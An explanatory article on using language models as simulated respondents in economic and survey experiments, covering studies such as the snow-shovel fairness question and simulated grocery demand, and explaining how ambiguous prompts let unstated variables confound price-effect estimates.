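# Language models as stand-ins for human subjects in economic experiments, and how ambiguous prompts confound the results

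## How does a language model stand in for a human subject?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to follow a given passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2022, researchers in economics, political science and marketing have also used language models as substitutes for people. The researcher describes a person and a situation to the model, asks how that person would answer or choose, and records the output as if a participant had given it. A language model prompted in this way is called a *simulated subject*.

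Some of these simulations imitate opinion polls. Others imitate experiments. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, changes one detail, such as the price of a product, and treats the difference between the answers as the effect of that detail. Experiments on people cost money and take weeks, and few shops would double their prices for a test, whereas a simulation runs in minutes.

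### From one question to 2,400 answers

A question about snow shovels makes a good example because people have already answered it. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reported telephone surveys of Toronto and Vancouver residents. One question described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Respondents could rate this as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Of the 107 people asked, 82% rated it unfair or very unfair.

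Four decades later, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the question to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They also varied the size of the price rise and the respondent's politics, which the original survey had held fixed or left unrecorded.

A researcher reaches the model through a programming interface, and each request is a *call*. The text of a call often consists of a *system prompt*, which contains general instructions, and a *user prompt*, which contains the question. In a shopping study from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025), the system prompt describes the model as a customer who fills in blanks and returns nothing else. The user prompt gives a product and its current price, with a blank for "purchase" or "not purchase". The model has to return nothing else because a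 program must tally thousands of these answers.

The next part of the prompt is the *persona*, a description of a person. Horton and colleagues used very short ones, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", with leftist, liberal, moderate and conservative in between. Other researchers write a paragraph giving the person's age, income, religion and political party. The scenario follows the persona. In this case, it is the story of the shop and the snowstorm, with one price filled in.

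Each call contains one persona and one price. The model has no access to earlier calls unless the researcher includes them in the prompt, so an answer about a $100 shovel cannot depend on an earlier answer about a $16 one. Horton and colleagues used four new prices ($16, $20, $40 and $100) and six personas, which makes 24 combinations, or cells. They collected 100 answers per cell, 2,400 in all.

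Asking a model the same question 100 times is useful only because its answers can differ. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities before the software picks. At temperature *T*, an option with probability *p* receives a weight proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose the model gives "unfair" a probability of 80% and "acceptable" 20%. At temperature 1, which Horton and colleagues used, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become roughly 94% and 6%, at 2 roughly 67% and 33%, and at zero the software always picks "unfair".

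The last step is to average the answers in each cell. The share that are "unfair" estimates the model's probability of answering "unfair", and with 100 draws the standard error of that share is at most five percentage points. If a model's probabilities are available, a researcher can read them directly instead of sampling. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) did this with two open models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They sampled answers from OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol because they could not access its probabilities.

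The shovel results were what most people would expect. The model rated the price increases unfair or very unfair under the socialist and leftist personas, and much more favorably under the conservative and libertarian ones. Larger increases got worse ratings. Horton and colleagues also coded the ratings from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair) and fitted a regression to separate the effects of politics and price. Each extra dollar lowered the rating by about 0.006 points, so going from $15 to $100 lowered it by about half a point. Moving from the socialist to the libertarian persona raised it by about 2.3 points, so politics had a much larger effect than price in this simulation.

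The simulation gives no single number to compare with the 82%, because the overall share depends on the mix of socialists and libertarians in the simulated sample. Kahneman and colleagues recorded little about who their respondents were. Horton and colleagues suggest that people in two large Canadian cities probably leaned left, which would fit the 82%, but they acknowledge that this is speculation.

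A second problem with the averages is that the answers behind them vary too little. In about half of the 24 cells, all 100 answers were identical. A hundred human socialists would differ in temper, in income and in whether they had recently bought a shovel. A hundred draws under one persona are samples from the same distribution, and the small standard error shows how precisely the researcher has estimated that distribution's average. Raising the temperature does not turn the draws into different people. Bang and colleagues tested higher temperatures, richer life stories and instructions to be diverse against a survey that asked most of its respondents the same questions again ten days later. People mostly repeated their answers. On Qwen, the simulated subjects with added variety were only 33–59% as consistent as the humans. The added variety came from each persona answering more randomly,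 whereas variety in a human sample comes from lasting differences between people.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) singles out four of the researcher's many choices: which model to use, what temperature or reasoning effort to set, how much demographic detail to give, and how to sample answers on a rating scale. Someone who tries enough combinations can probably find one that gives the desired result. Horton and colleagues acknowledge this danger, publish their code, and rerun the study with altered wording. They translated the shovel question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten variants (a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday, for instance), and then had it write ten more intended to change the answers. In both sets of GPT-4 variants, the left-leaning personas still rated price rises as less fair than the right-leaning ones did.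 In the translations, the liberal persona was slightly more tolerant of price rises than the moderate and conservative ones, though the socialist and libertarian personas stayed far apart.

### Silicon samples and *Homo silicus*

Before the shovel study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a way to decide whom to put into the sample. In *Out of One, Many*, they based their personas on real people. For each respondent in a large American election survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory from that person's own answers, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, then continued the text. One backstory described a young, upper-class white man, conservative and strongly Republican, who had to give four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. The model continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist", "Atheist".

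Argyle and colleagues called the resulting set of answers a *silicon sample*. Its logic is a weighted average. Write *V* for a vote and *B* for a backstory:

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*), summed over all backstories.

The model supplies the first term, the chance that a person of a given background votes a certain way, and the human survey supplies the second, how common that background is. Taking P(*B*) from a representative survey corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public, but it does not correct errors in the first term. Argyle and colleagues therefore introduced *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in human groups. They held that researchers must establish it separately for each subject area.

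The method appeared to work well for simulating American votes. The silicon sample for 2012 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote, against 40.4% among the survey's respondents. For Donald Trump in 2016, the figures were 43.2% and 47.7%. Voters with no party leaning were a harder test, because party membership is usually enough to predict a vote. In 2020, the simulated and reported votes of these independents agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

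Survey answers are also easier to simulate than behaviour in an experiment. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated behaviour by rerunning four classic studies on a series of GPT models. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the split, which leaves both with nothing. Aher and colleagues wrote prompts about, for example, a Ms. Huang considering an offer from a Mr. Wagner, and varied the offer from $0 to $10 across 10,000 pairs of names. The names served as personas. The most capable model tested in this game rarely accepted offers of $0 or $1 and almost always accepted offers of $5 or more, much as people do. The size of the offer hardly affected the smallest model's decisions.

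They also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure orders the participant to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. In the simulation, 75 of 100 subjects continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's original. The fourth study went wrong because most simulated participants in the newer models gave exactly the right figure when asked to estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it.

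Aher and colleagues took a sensible precaution against tuning prompts to produce a particular result. They stopped adjusting a prompt's wording once the model reliably returned one of the permitted answers, and only then looked at the experimental result.

Economists have long reasoned with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally. They give this person a budget, some information and some preferences, then work out mathematically what the person would do. In the first version of the paper (2023), Horton, then the sole author, proposed that a language model can be used in the same way, and called it *Homo silicus*. The researcher describes these conditions in plain English and runs the model to see what it does.

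On this view, a simulated experiment resembles data collection but should be treated like economic theory. It can suggest that an effect exists and why, but experiments with human subjects must then confirm it. Horton and colleagues therefore say that they "recapitulate" older experiments rather than "replicate" them. They also point out that a standard formula for how people share money between two players has no term for friendship between the players or for a third player. To include either, a researcher would have to rewrite the formula and estimate it again, but with a language model they can add a sentence to the prompt.

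I think every version of this position has a drawback. Nobody can list GPT-4's assumptions and inspect each one, as a theorist can with an equation.

### Why it might work, and what people want it for

Horton and colleagues trace a model's knowledge of human behaviour to two kinds of text. The first is published social science, which reports findings explicitly, such as that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The second is everything else, including reviews, forum posts, news stories and novels, in which people haggle, complain about prices and explain why they took one job over another. These texts contain a great deal of economic behaviour, though nobody wrote them to document it. Later training makes the model follow instructions, which is why a one-line persona can shift its answers so far.

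A model might merely recite studies from its training text. Horton and colleagues address this with an experiment on sharing money, which almost certainly appears in the training text of every model they tried. Without a persona, the models' choices differed markedly from those of the original human subjects. This counts against recitation, but it is less reassuring about whether the models behave like people. The reworded shovel questions have a similar limit. They show that the pattern does not depend on shovels, but any model trained on political writing will have been exposed to the idea that socialists dislike profiteering, whatever the product.

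Another objection is that training text records what people say, while economists have good reason to put more trust in what people do. Horton and colleagues reply that much of the text describes actual purchases, or people explaining their real intentions to third parties. How well this answers the objection surely depends on the subject. Horton and colleagues advise using simulations when the internet covers the setting well and human results exist for a related task.

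Most proposed uses are modest. A simulation can serve as a pilot, a trial run that shows whether a question is confusing or a result depends on its wording. Simulations can be cheap to run, and one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. A simulation can also provide the expected effect for a *power calculation*, which estimates how many human subjects a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The required number of subjects is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so if the simulated effect is twice as large as the real one, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

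Market researchers have taken the idea further. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes proposals to use silicon samples in the early stages of marketing studies. It also describes a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive to predict interest in new personal-care products. In this method, the model writes a free-text reaction, and software converts it into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Gui and Toubia list about a dozen firms that sell broadly similar services. The *Homo silicus* paper discloses that all three of its authors have a financial interest in one of these firms, Expected Parrot.

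### What an experiment has to hold constant

A firm that asks how a higher price would affect its sales is asking about cause and effect, and the rest of the subject depends on a few ideas from the theory of experiments.

The *treatment* is the factor that the researcher varies on purpose. In another pair of questions from Kahneman and colleagues, the treatment is the description of a price increase. In both questions, a car dealer facing a shortage raises the price of a popular model by $200. Some respondents heard that the dealer had been charging the list price and now charged $200 more, and 71% called this unfair. Others heard that the dealer had been giving a $200 discount and now withdrew it, and 42% called that unfair.

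Every respondent has two *potential outcomes*: the answer they would give to the first version and the answer they would give to the second. The effect of the treatment on that person is the difference between the two, and the *average treatment effect* is the mean of those differences over everyone:

average treatment effect = average of [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)],

where *Y*(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, since each respondent hears one version. What the researcher has is a difference between two groups, here 71 − 42 = 29 percentage points. It estimates the average treatment effect if the groups are alike in everything else that influences the answer.

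*Randomisation* makes the two groups alike. If a coin toss decides which version each respondent hears, the toss has no connection with anyone's income, mood or history with car dealers. Large groups then have nearly the same mix of such traits, including traits that the researcher never measured or thought of. This works because the respondents had those traits before the coin toss.

Without randomisation, a study risks *confounding*, the bias that arises when something else that affects the outcome varies with the treatment. For example, hotels charge more and fill more rooms in the holiday season, so a naive reading of their records would suggest that raising the price attracts guests. The season is the confounder because it increases both the price and the number of people who want a room.

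Researchers also keep human subjects *blind* by not telling them how the experiment is designed. People who know what a study compares may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Blinding also keeps the situation closer to real life, where a shopper sees one price and no list of alternatives. Kahneman and colleagues never asked the same respondent two contrasting questions. Most simulations have copied this practice by using a *blinded prompt*, which presents one condition and does not mention an experiment.

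When the treatment is a price, the result is a *demand curve*, which gives the quantity that people would buy at each price with everything else unchanged. In a survey or a simulation, the quantity is usually the share of subjects who say they would buy. Economists summarise the steepness of the curve by the *price elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity demanded for a one per cent change in price:

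price elasticity = (% change in quantity) ÷ (% change in price).

If a shop raises a price from $5.00 to $5.50 and weekly sales fall from 100 to 85, the elasticity is −15% ÷ 10% = −1.5.

Because every call to a language model starts afresh, a researcher can place the same persona at each price and collect all of its potential outcomes, which seems better than any human experiment can offer. Horton and colleagues did the equivalent in a study of budget choices, where each of 24 personas faced all four versions of the question. But the comparison is sound only if the person and the setting stay the same when the price changes. A human shopper already has an income, a memory of last week's prices and knowledge of the shop across the road, whereas the model fills in details like these when the prompt leaves them out. Horton and colleagues consider this a strength, because it lets a short description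 yield a coherent answer. Gui and Toubia found that, in blinded prompts, the details the model fills in can change with the price.

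## What happens when only the price in a prompt is changed?

Gui and Toubia changed only the price in prompts about groceries. Economists can be confident that people buy less of an ordinary grocery product when its price goes up, so any other result means something is wrong with the simulation.

They started from the 40 top categories of packaged consumer goods in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's 2019 study of American retail chains. In each category they picked a top-selling product from Walmart's website and noted its regular price in about April 2024. Each product appeared at 11 prices, from zero to double the regular price, in steps of 20% of the regular price. An item that normally costs $5 would appear at $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $10.

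The simulated shopper was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Gui and Toubia used only the July 2024 version, so that an update could not change the results partway through. They collected 50 answers at temperature 1 for each combination of product and price, for a total of 22,000 answers to the purchase question. They expressed each price as a fraction of the product's regular price so that they could average over cheap and expensive products.

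The prompts were blinded, and for a given product only the price changed.

### Filling in the blanks

Gui and Toubia first checked what the model would supply for facts that the prompt left out. One prompt placed the customer in front of a named product in a grocery store. It included the line "The last time you purchased this product, it was priced at", followed by a blank, and then gave the current price. The model had to fill in the blank with a number. Two other prompts had blanks for a competing product's price and the number of days until the product expired.

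When the prompt stated a higher current price for the product, the model filled in a higher price for the last purchase, a higher competitor price and a later expiry date.

These are good guesses about real shops. Prices tend to change slowly, so a product that costs $8 today probably cost about $8 last month. Competing brands use similar ingredients and are sold in the same shops, in the same expensive or cheap neighbourhoods, so their prices move together. Shops mark down food that is about to expire, so a very low price often means a short shelf life. A person who saw only the price would make similar guesses.

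In an experiment, the same guesses are errors. Here the researchers set the price using their own list of 11 multiples, and multiplying today's price by 1.6 cannot change what somebody paid last month. The past price is the clearest case because it comes before the treatment. The rival's price and the date on the packet are a little less clear. A rival may well respond to a price change within a few weeks, but not while the shopper is standing in front of the shelf, and the date was on the packet before the price tag was.

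The list of such variables has no obvious end. In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Gui and Toubia used GPT-4 and also asked about prices in a neighbouring store and the temperature outside. They named temperature as an unexpected factor that could still distort the effect of price on demand. Temperature affects demand for cold drinks, but few researchers would think to mention it in a prompt about the price of cola.

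The three links in the later version all give a simulated shopper extra reasons to buy at a high price. If the competing product costs more too, the shopper saves less by switching. If the shopper paid nearly as much last time, today's price does not feel like an increase. If the more expensive item is also fresher, it is worth more. Simulated demand should therefore fall too little as the price goes up.

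### The purchase decisions

In the second part of the experiment, the only blank left for the model was the decision to purchase or not.

Gui and Toubia also asked people the question. They registered their design and exclusion rules in advance, then recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, which supplies participants for online research, paying extra for a sample representative of the US population. Nine failed the attention checks, which left 991. Each respondent saw all 40 products in random order and said whether they would buy each one at a randomly drawn price.

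The human answers gave an ordinary demand curve, with fewer purchases at higher prices, but the simulated answers gave an inverted U. The model became more likely to buy as the price rose from zero, then less likely at higher prices. If the rising part of this curve were accurate, a shop with very low prices could attract more customers by raising them.

A price of zero is a somewhat unfair test because, as Gui and Toubia acknowledge, few texts describe a supermarket giving its products away. But the curve keeps its inverted-U shape when they remove that point. Sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for the shape either. Each point on the average curve is based on 2,000 answers (50 for each of 40 products), so its standard error is at most about one percentage point.

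The human curve is also stable when researchers repeat the survey. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans the same 40 questions twice, about two weeks apart and at the same prices, and the two average demand curves were practically indistinguishable. Individual answers varied more. In a sample of 600 of these repeated questions, covering 30 people and 20 products, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) found that people gave the same answer 85% of the time.

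Even stable answers to these surveys measure only what people say they would buy, since nobody paid for anything or took anything home. That makes the benchmark good enough to show that demand should slope down, but weaker evidence of how steeply, because respondents could say yes to an $8 carton of juice without having to pay for it.

In the 2023 version, Gui and Toubia reported a different failure. They asked GPT-4 to rate the likelihood of a purchase from 0 to 100 at prices within 60% of the regular price, and the average demand curve was implausibly flat. They also asked for a yes or no on buying a 12-can pack of Coca-Cola, collecting 500 answers at each price, and every answer was yes.

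### Does the first result explain the second?

Gui and Toubia argue that the demand curve comes out wrong because the unstated variables change with the price and affect the decision to buy. Their experiment shows that the variables change and that the curve is wrong, but it does not directly show that one causes the other.

The gap arises because the two sets of answers come from separate calls. A model that has to fill in a past price will produce one. When the prompt asks only about buying, the model may not compute anything that corresponds to a past price, and if it does, that number may not affect the answer. When Gui and Toubia write that a model "interprets" a prompt in some way, they mean only that its answers match those one would get under that interpretation. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it makes it harder to say which unstated variable, if any, affected the answers.

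The shape of the curve is a further difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra dollar on a product's price lowers the chance of a purchase by five percentage points, and each extra dollar on its competitor's price raises it by three. If the two prices rise together dollar for dollar, the measured fall is two points per dollar instead of five. The curve is too flat, as in the 2023 results, but it still slopes down. It would slope up only if the competitor's price rose by more than $1.67 for every extra dollar on the product. Past prices would also have trouble explaining an upward slope, since a shopper who paid about the same last time has no reason to prefer paying more.

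The expiry date is a more plausible explanation for the rising part of the curve, because a low price can suggest a problem with the product itself. Juice at a fifth of its normal price might be about to go off. If this explanation is right, the inverted U should be pronounced for fresh food and faint for products that keep for years. Curves for individual products could test this, but a curve averaged over 40 products cannot.

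A rival explanation is that the model treats very low prices as mistakes. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) reports the same inverted U for the larger GPT-4o, whose written reasoning treated a price of zero as a possible error and a reason not to buy. The same could happen at a price of 20%. Whether this counts as confounding depends partly on the definition. The prompt does not state whether the price tag is correct, and if the model assumes it is probably wrong only when the price is low, an unstated variable has again changed with the treatment. But it would not be any of the three variables that Gui and Toubia measured.

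The form of the question also matters, and other researchers have obtained much more sensible demand curves by asking differently. When Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024) had GPT choose between Colgate toothpaste and a $4 tube of Crest, demand for Colgate fell as its price rose. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated a choice among diaper brands, with 1,000 runs at each price of Pampers. The share choosing Pampers mostly fell as the price rose, but it increased slightly at prices of 35 and 40.

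So language models don't always produce an inverted U when a price changes. The toothpaste result is consistent with the confounding account, since the competitor costs $4 in every prompt and its price can't rise with Colgate's. But it is equally consistent with another explanation, which is that the question gives two prices, and comparing them is easier than judging one alone.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the confounding account comes from the digital twins in *Twin-2K-500*. A digital twin is a simulated subject whose persona is one real person's answers to a long questionnaire, here covering personality, finances, reasoning and much else. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a later model in the same line, answer the 40 purchase questions as each person. The average demand curve sloped down at every positive price and went wrong only when the product was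 free.

A questionnaire of this kind fixes who the shopper is but leaves open the price of the competing juice, the date on the carton and what the shopper paid last time. If those three variables were enough to produce the inverted U, they should have produced it here too. Perhaps the kind of person being simulated had changed with the price and the questionnaires prevented that, or perhaps the later model is better at this task. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities, because the model and the persona changed together.

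The original experiment also asked each person 40 questions but each model call only one, a difference Gui and Toubia acknowledge in a footnote. They point out, correctly, that separate calls are standard in simulations, but the difference may matter a good deal. If the 11 prices were equally likely, a typical respondent saw three or four free products and about as many at double the regular price. After a few screens, most people would surely realise that the prices were arbitrary and stop looking for a reason behind any one of them. The human subjects were officially blind to the design, but they had every chance to work it out from earlier questions, which the model's prompts did not include.

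The survey data could show how much this matters. Because the products came in random order, the respondents' first answers can be analyzed as a separate experiment in which nobody has yet seen a second price. There are about 90 such answers at each of the 11 prices, enough to detect a large hump but not a slight one. If these first answers also slope down, the comparison with the model holds. If they bend at low prices as the model's do, people also draw conclusions from a suspiciously cheap carton of juice until they learn that the price means nothing, and part of the gap between the human and simulated curves comes from differences in what people and the model were shown.

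## When is a prompt ambiguous, and how does that bias a causal estimate?

Gui and Toubia attribute their inverted-U demand curve to the prompt rather than to GPT-4o mini. They argue that a line such as "The product is priced at $8" can be read as either of two questions with different answers, and that no model can answer both correctly.

### One prompt for two questions

The argument starts with a researcher who has a question in mind and must put it into words. A *prompting strategy* is the rule for doing so. Formally, it is a function

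*s*: *Q* → *P*

that assigns a prompt *p* in the set *P* to each question *q* in the set *Q*. The strategy is *ambiguous* if it assigns the same prompt to two questions with different correct answers. In symbols, *s*(*q*₁) = *s*(*q*₂) = *p*, although the correct answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ differ. The shared prompt is then an *ambiguous prompt*.

Gui and Toubia's impossibility theorem states that, under an ambiguous prompting strategy, no language model can answer every question correctly. If we treat the model as a function *f* from prompts to answers, the proof takes two lines:

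1. Suppose the model answers *q*₁ correctly, so that *f*(*s*(*q*₁)) = *f*(*p*) = *a*₁.
2. Then *f*(*s*(*q*₂)) = *f*(*p*) = *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂, so it answers *q*₂ incorrectly.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's size or training, so it applies to every future model. It would also apply to a human expert who received only the prompt.

Random sampling does not resolve the ambiguity, even though a model at temperature 1 can return different answers to the same prompt. A demand study measures the share of answers that are purchases, and each prompt has only one such share. If a model followed each reading half the time, its share would fall between the correct shares for the two readings and be wrong for both.

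### Setting a price and seeing a price

The prompt can be read as a question about what the shopper would do if someone set the price to $8 and changed nothing else (the *interventional reading*), or about what shoppers do when the price happens to be $8 (the *observational reading*). With *Y* for the purchase and *D* for the price, the first is usually written P(*Y* | do(*D*)) and the second P(*Y* | *D*). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

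Suppose we describe a market with one equation per variable. One equation gives the price, which depends on the neighbourhood, the shop's costs and the prices of rival brands, and another gives the shopper's decision. *Caliper* (2026), a study of causal reasoning in language models, defines do(*X* = *x*) as removing the equation for *X* and fixing *X* at *x*. If we do this to the price, it no longer depends on the neighbourhood and so gives no information about it. P(*Y* | *D*) keeps the price equation, so a high price is evidence of whatever usually makes prices high.

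The two can differ a great deal. In the following invented market, half the shoppers live in wealthy areas and half in ordinary ones.

| Area | Share who buy at $4 | Share who buy at $6 | How often the price is $6 (otherwise $4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If every shop set its price to $4, 60% of shoppers would buy, and if every shop set it to $6, 45% would. But the shops' records show 54% buying at either price, because 80% of the shoppers who see the $6 price live in wealthy areas and 80% of those who see the $4 price live in ordinary ones. The records are accurate, and they make the price look irrelevant even though a higher price reduces sales in both kinds of area.

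A simulation can make the same mistake if the prompt does not mention the area and the model infers it from the price. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, express the general problem as a difference between two weighted averages. Let *X* stand for all the traits of a simulated person, *L* for the traits stated in the prompt and *A* for the treatment. The average outcome under treatment *a* is then

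in an experiment: Σ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X*, *L*] × P(*X* | *L*)

in a simulation: Σ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X*, *L*] × P(*X* | *A* = *a*, *L*)

where E means the expected value and the sum runs over all possible sets of traits. Only the weights differ. In the invented market, an experiment gives each area a weight of 50% at both prices, while the simulation gives the wealthy areas 20% at $4 and 80% at $6.

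Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which a language model works. The model receives the stated traits and the treatment together and only then fills in the rest, so the treatment can affect traits that should have been fixed before it.

A simulation can be observational even when the researcher chose every price in it, because the prompt may leave unclear whether the price in the shop was an experimenter's choice or the result of ordinary trading. This distinction does not matter for the text of the prompt itself. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that setting a root variable, one with no causes inside the system, gives the same probabilities as observing it, and a model's prompt is a root variable. A simulation is therefore a sound experiment on how the wording of a prompt affects the model's output.

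Adding detail to a prompt can give it more possible readings. Gui and Toubia give the example of a prompt about whether a customer would buy a 12-pack of regular Coke for $4.99. In the prompt, the customer has recently read an article about sugar and health, each 12-ounce can has 39 grams of sugar, and there is a soda tax of 12 cents an ounce. Gui and Toubia list three readings, in which the treatment is the price, the article or the information about sugar.

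The correct answer depends on which reading is meant. If the article is the treatment, the researcher wants to know what happens when ordinary customers are made to read it. If the price is the treatment, the article helps describe the customer, and someone who chooses to read about sugar may well have been avoiding Coke already. Each of the three facts could be set by the researcher or merely observed, which gives eight combinations.

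The tax adds another difficulty, which Gui and Toubia do not discuss. A 12-pack contains 144 ounces, so the tax comes to $17.28, more than three times the stated price. The figure may be a slip, but the prompt is also unclear about whether the $4.99 includes the tax, so the customer could pay either $4.99 or $22.27.

### From a guess about a rival to the wrong price

Gui and Toubia describe the resulting bias with a simple equation:

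*Y* = β*D* + *U*

Here *Y* is the share of shoppers who buy, *D* is the price, β is the true effect of the price and *U* is everything else that affects purchases. A researcher who fits a straight line to the answers gets a slope equal to the covariance of *Y* and *D* (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of *D* (a measure of how much the price varies). Substituting β*D* + *U* for *Y* gives

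fitted slope = Cov(β*D* + *U*, *D*) ÷ Var(*D*) = β + Cov(*U*, *D*) ÷ Var(*D*).

The last term is the bias. Randomisation makes it zero on average in an experiment on people, but a model may fill in parts of *U* differently depending on the price.

The bias can go in either direction. If the model treats a high price as a sign that rival products are expensive too, *U* rises with the price and simulated demand falls too slowly. If it treats a high price as a sign of inflation and tight household budgets, *U* falls as the price rises and simulated demand falls too fast.

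In an example with invented numbers, 50% of shoppers buy a product at $5, and each extra dollar lowers that share by 20 percentage points. The elasticity at a point on a linear demand curve is the slope times price divided by quantity, so the true elasticity here is −20 × 5 ÷ 50 = −2.0.

Suppose the model responds as if the rival brand's price rises by $0.80 for each $1 increase in this product's price, and each $1 increase in the rival's price adds 15 percentage points to this product's share. The bias is 15 × 0.80 = 12 points per dollar. The fitted slope is −20 + 12 = −8, and the simulated elasticity is −8 × 5 ÷ 50 = −0.8.

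The difference matters because a price rise increases revenue when the elasticity is between −1 and zero, but reduces it when the elasticity is below −1. At −2.0, for example, the revenue lost from fewer sales exceeds the extra revenue from each item sold. The table gives revenue per 100 shoppers.

| Price | True share | True revenue | Simulated share | Simulated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 60% | $270 | 54% | $243 |
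| $5.00 | 50% | $250 | 50% | $250 |
| $5.50 | 40% | $220 | 46% | $253 |

Based on the simulation, the firm would raise its price when it should cut it. If both lines stay straight, simulated revenue peaks at about $5.63 and true revenue at $3.75. At $5.63, the firm would take in about $211 per 100 shoppers, compared with $250 at its current price and $281 at $3.75.

With a smaller error, the firm would still have learned that it should cut its price. The simulated elasticity would have stayed more negative than −1 if the model had assumed that the rival's price rose by less than about $0.67 for each dollar increase in the firm's price.

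The −8 estimate could still be useful for forecasting. If a jump in ingredient costs raised both brands' prices in the same proportion as the model assumed, the firm's sales would fall by about 8 points for each extra dollar on its own price. But the firm had asked about the effect of changing its own price alone, which −8 does not measure.

### Which question does the model answer?

The theorem applies equally to both readings. A model that always gave the interventional answer would also satisfy it, since that model would be wrong only for people who meant the observational question. The bias in a price experiment therefore depends on a separate, empirical claim that models tend to adopt the observational reading.

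In the worked example, if a fraction *w* of the model's answers follow the observational reading and the rest follow the interventional one, the fitted slope is −20 + 12*w*. The elasticity crosses −1, reversing the advice, only when *w* exceeds five-sixths. A smaller positive *w* still makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is.

Gui and Toubia think it plausible that models lean toward observational estimates, because they learn mostly from observational data, and their fill-in-the-blank results support this. *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* describes a research design for testing whether a model's output gives causal or observational estimates, and applies it to one published political-science article.

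One objection is that training text also includes published experiments. As Horton and colleagues point out, any economics textbook contains the observation that people prefer lower prices, all else equal. Ordinary text contains causal claims too, such as a reviewer's remark that they stopped buying a cereal after the shop raised its price. A model has plenty of material for constructing the interventional answer.

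Recent models also do well when a prompt makes the causal question explicit. *CausalT5k* (2026) asked six models 1,360 questions about interventions in which a correlation seemed to support a false causal claim. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the false claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 1.5%. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests models as data analysts, the average pass rate on confounding tasks was about 95%.

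Kong and colleagues gave the shopping prompt, with an added instruction to reason step by step, to five models of this calibre, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4. None reproduced the human demand pattern. Together, these results fit the idea that the models can handle an interventional question but do not treat the plain shopping prompt as one. The comparison is loose, though, because judging a causal claim is a different task from playing a shopper, and the newest model in the shopping test dates from August 2025.

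More experiments in the training text might not change this. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small models from scratch on artificial worlds in which a hidden common cause makes two quantities move in opposite directions, although raising one would raise the other. Increasing the share of interventional examples in the training data from zero to 100% did not make the models better at predicting the direction of the effect when the prompt contained observational records. At 100%, their answers had the right direction in 7 of 50 worlds and the wrong one in 29, and hardly changed with the input in the other 14.

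A model whose prompts contained only interventional records got the direction right in 41 of the 50 worlds. Xun also tested a model trained on prompts with both kinds of record, deleting the observational records from the test prompts. Without further training, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. The model had learned to use interventional records, but observational records in the prompt overrode them.

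These models had about 26 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from artificial data rather than ordinary text. The effect persisted in a version with 930 million, still small by current standards. A shopping prompt contains a single price and no table of records, so the parallel is only partial. But Xun's result is evidence against the assumption that a model exposed to enough experiments will answer experimentally by default.

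The observational reading may also not reproduce a real market. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about real-world distributions, points out that a model with the wrong observational distribution is not guaranteed to answer questions about interventions correctly either. In the worked example, the $0.80 is the model's assumption, and the figure in the firm's market might be $0.30, so the firm could not correct the simulation by measuring how the two prices really move together and subtracting the corresponding bias.

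### Is the shopping prompt really ambiguous?

By the formal definition, a prompt is ambiguous only if the strategy uses it for at least two questions. If a laboratory sends the shopping prompt only when it wants the interventional answer, the prompt is not ambiguous in this sense, and the theorem places no limit on how well a model could answer it. Gui and Toubia's practical advice is to check whether a prompt is open to several interpretations. This is a different test because it depends on what the words could mean rather than on how one researcher uses them.

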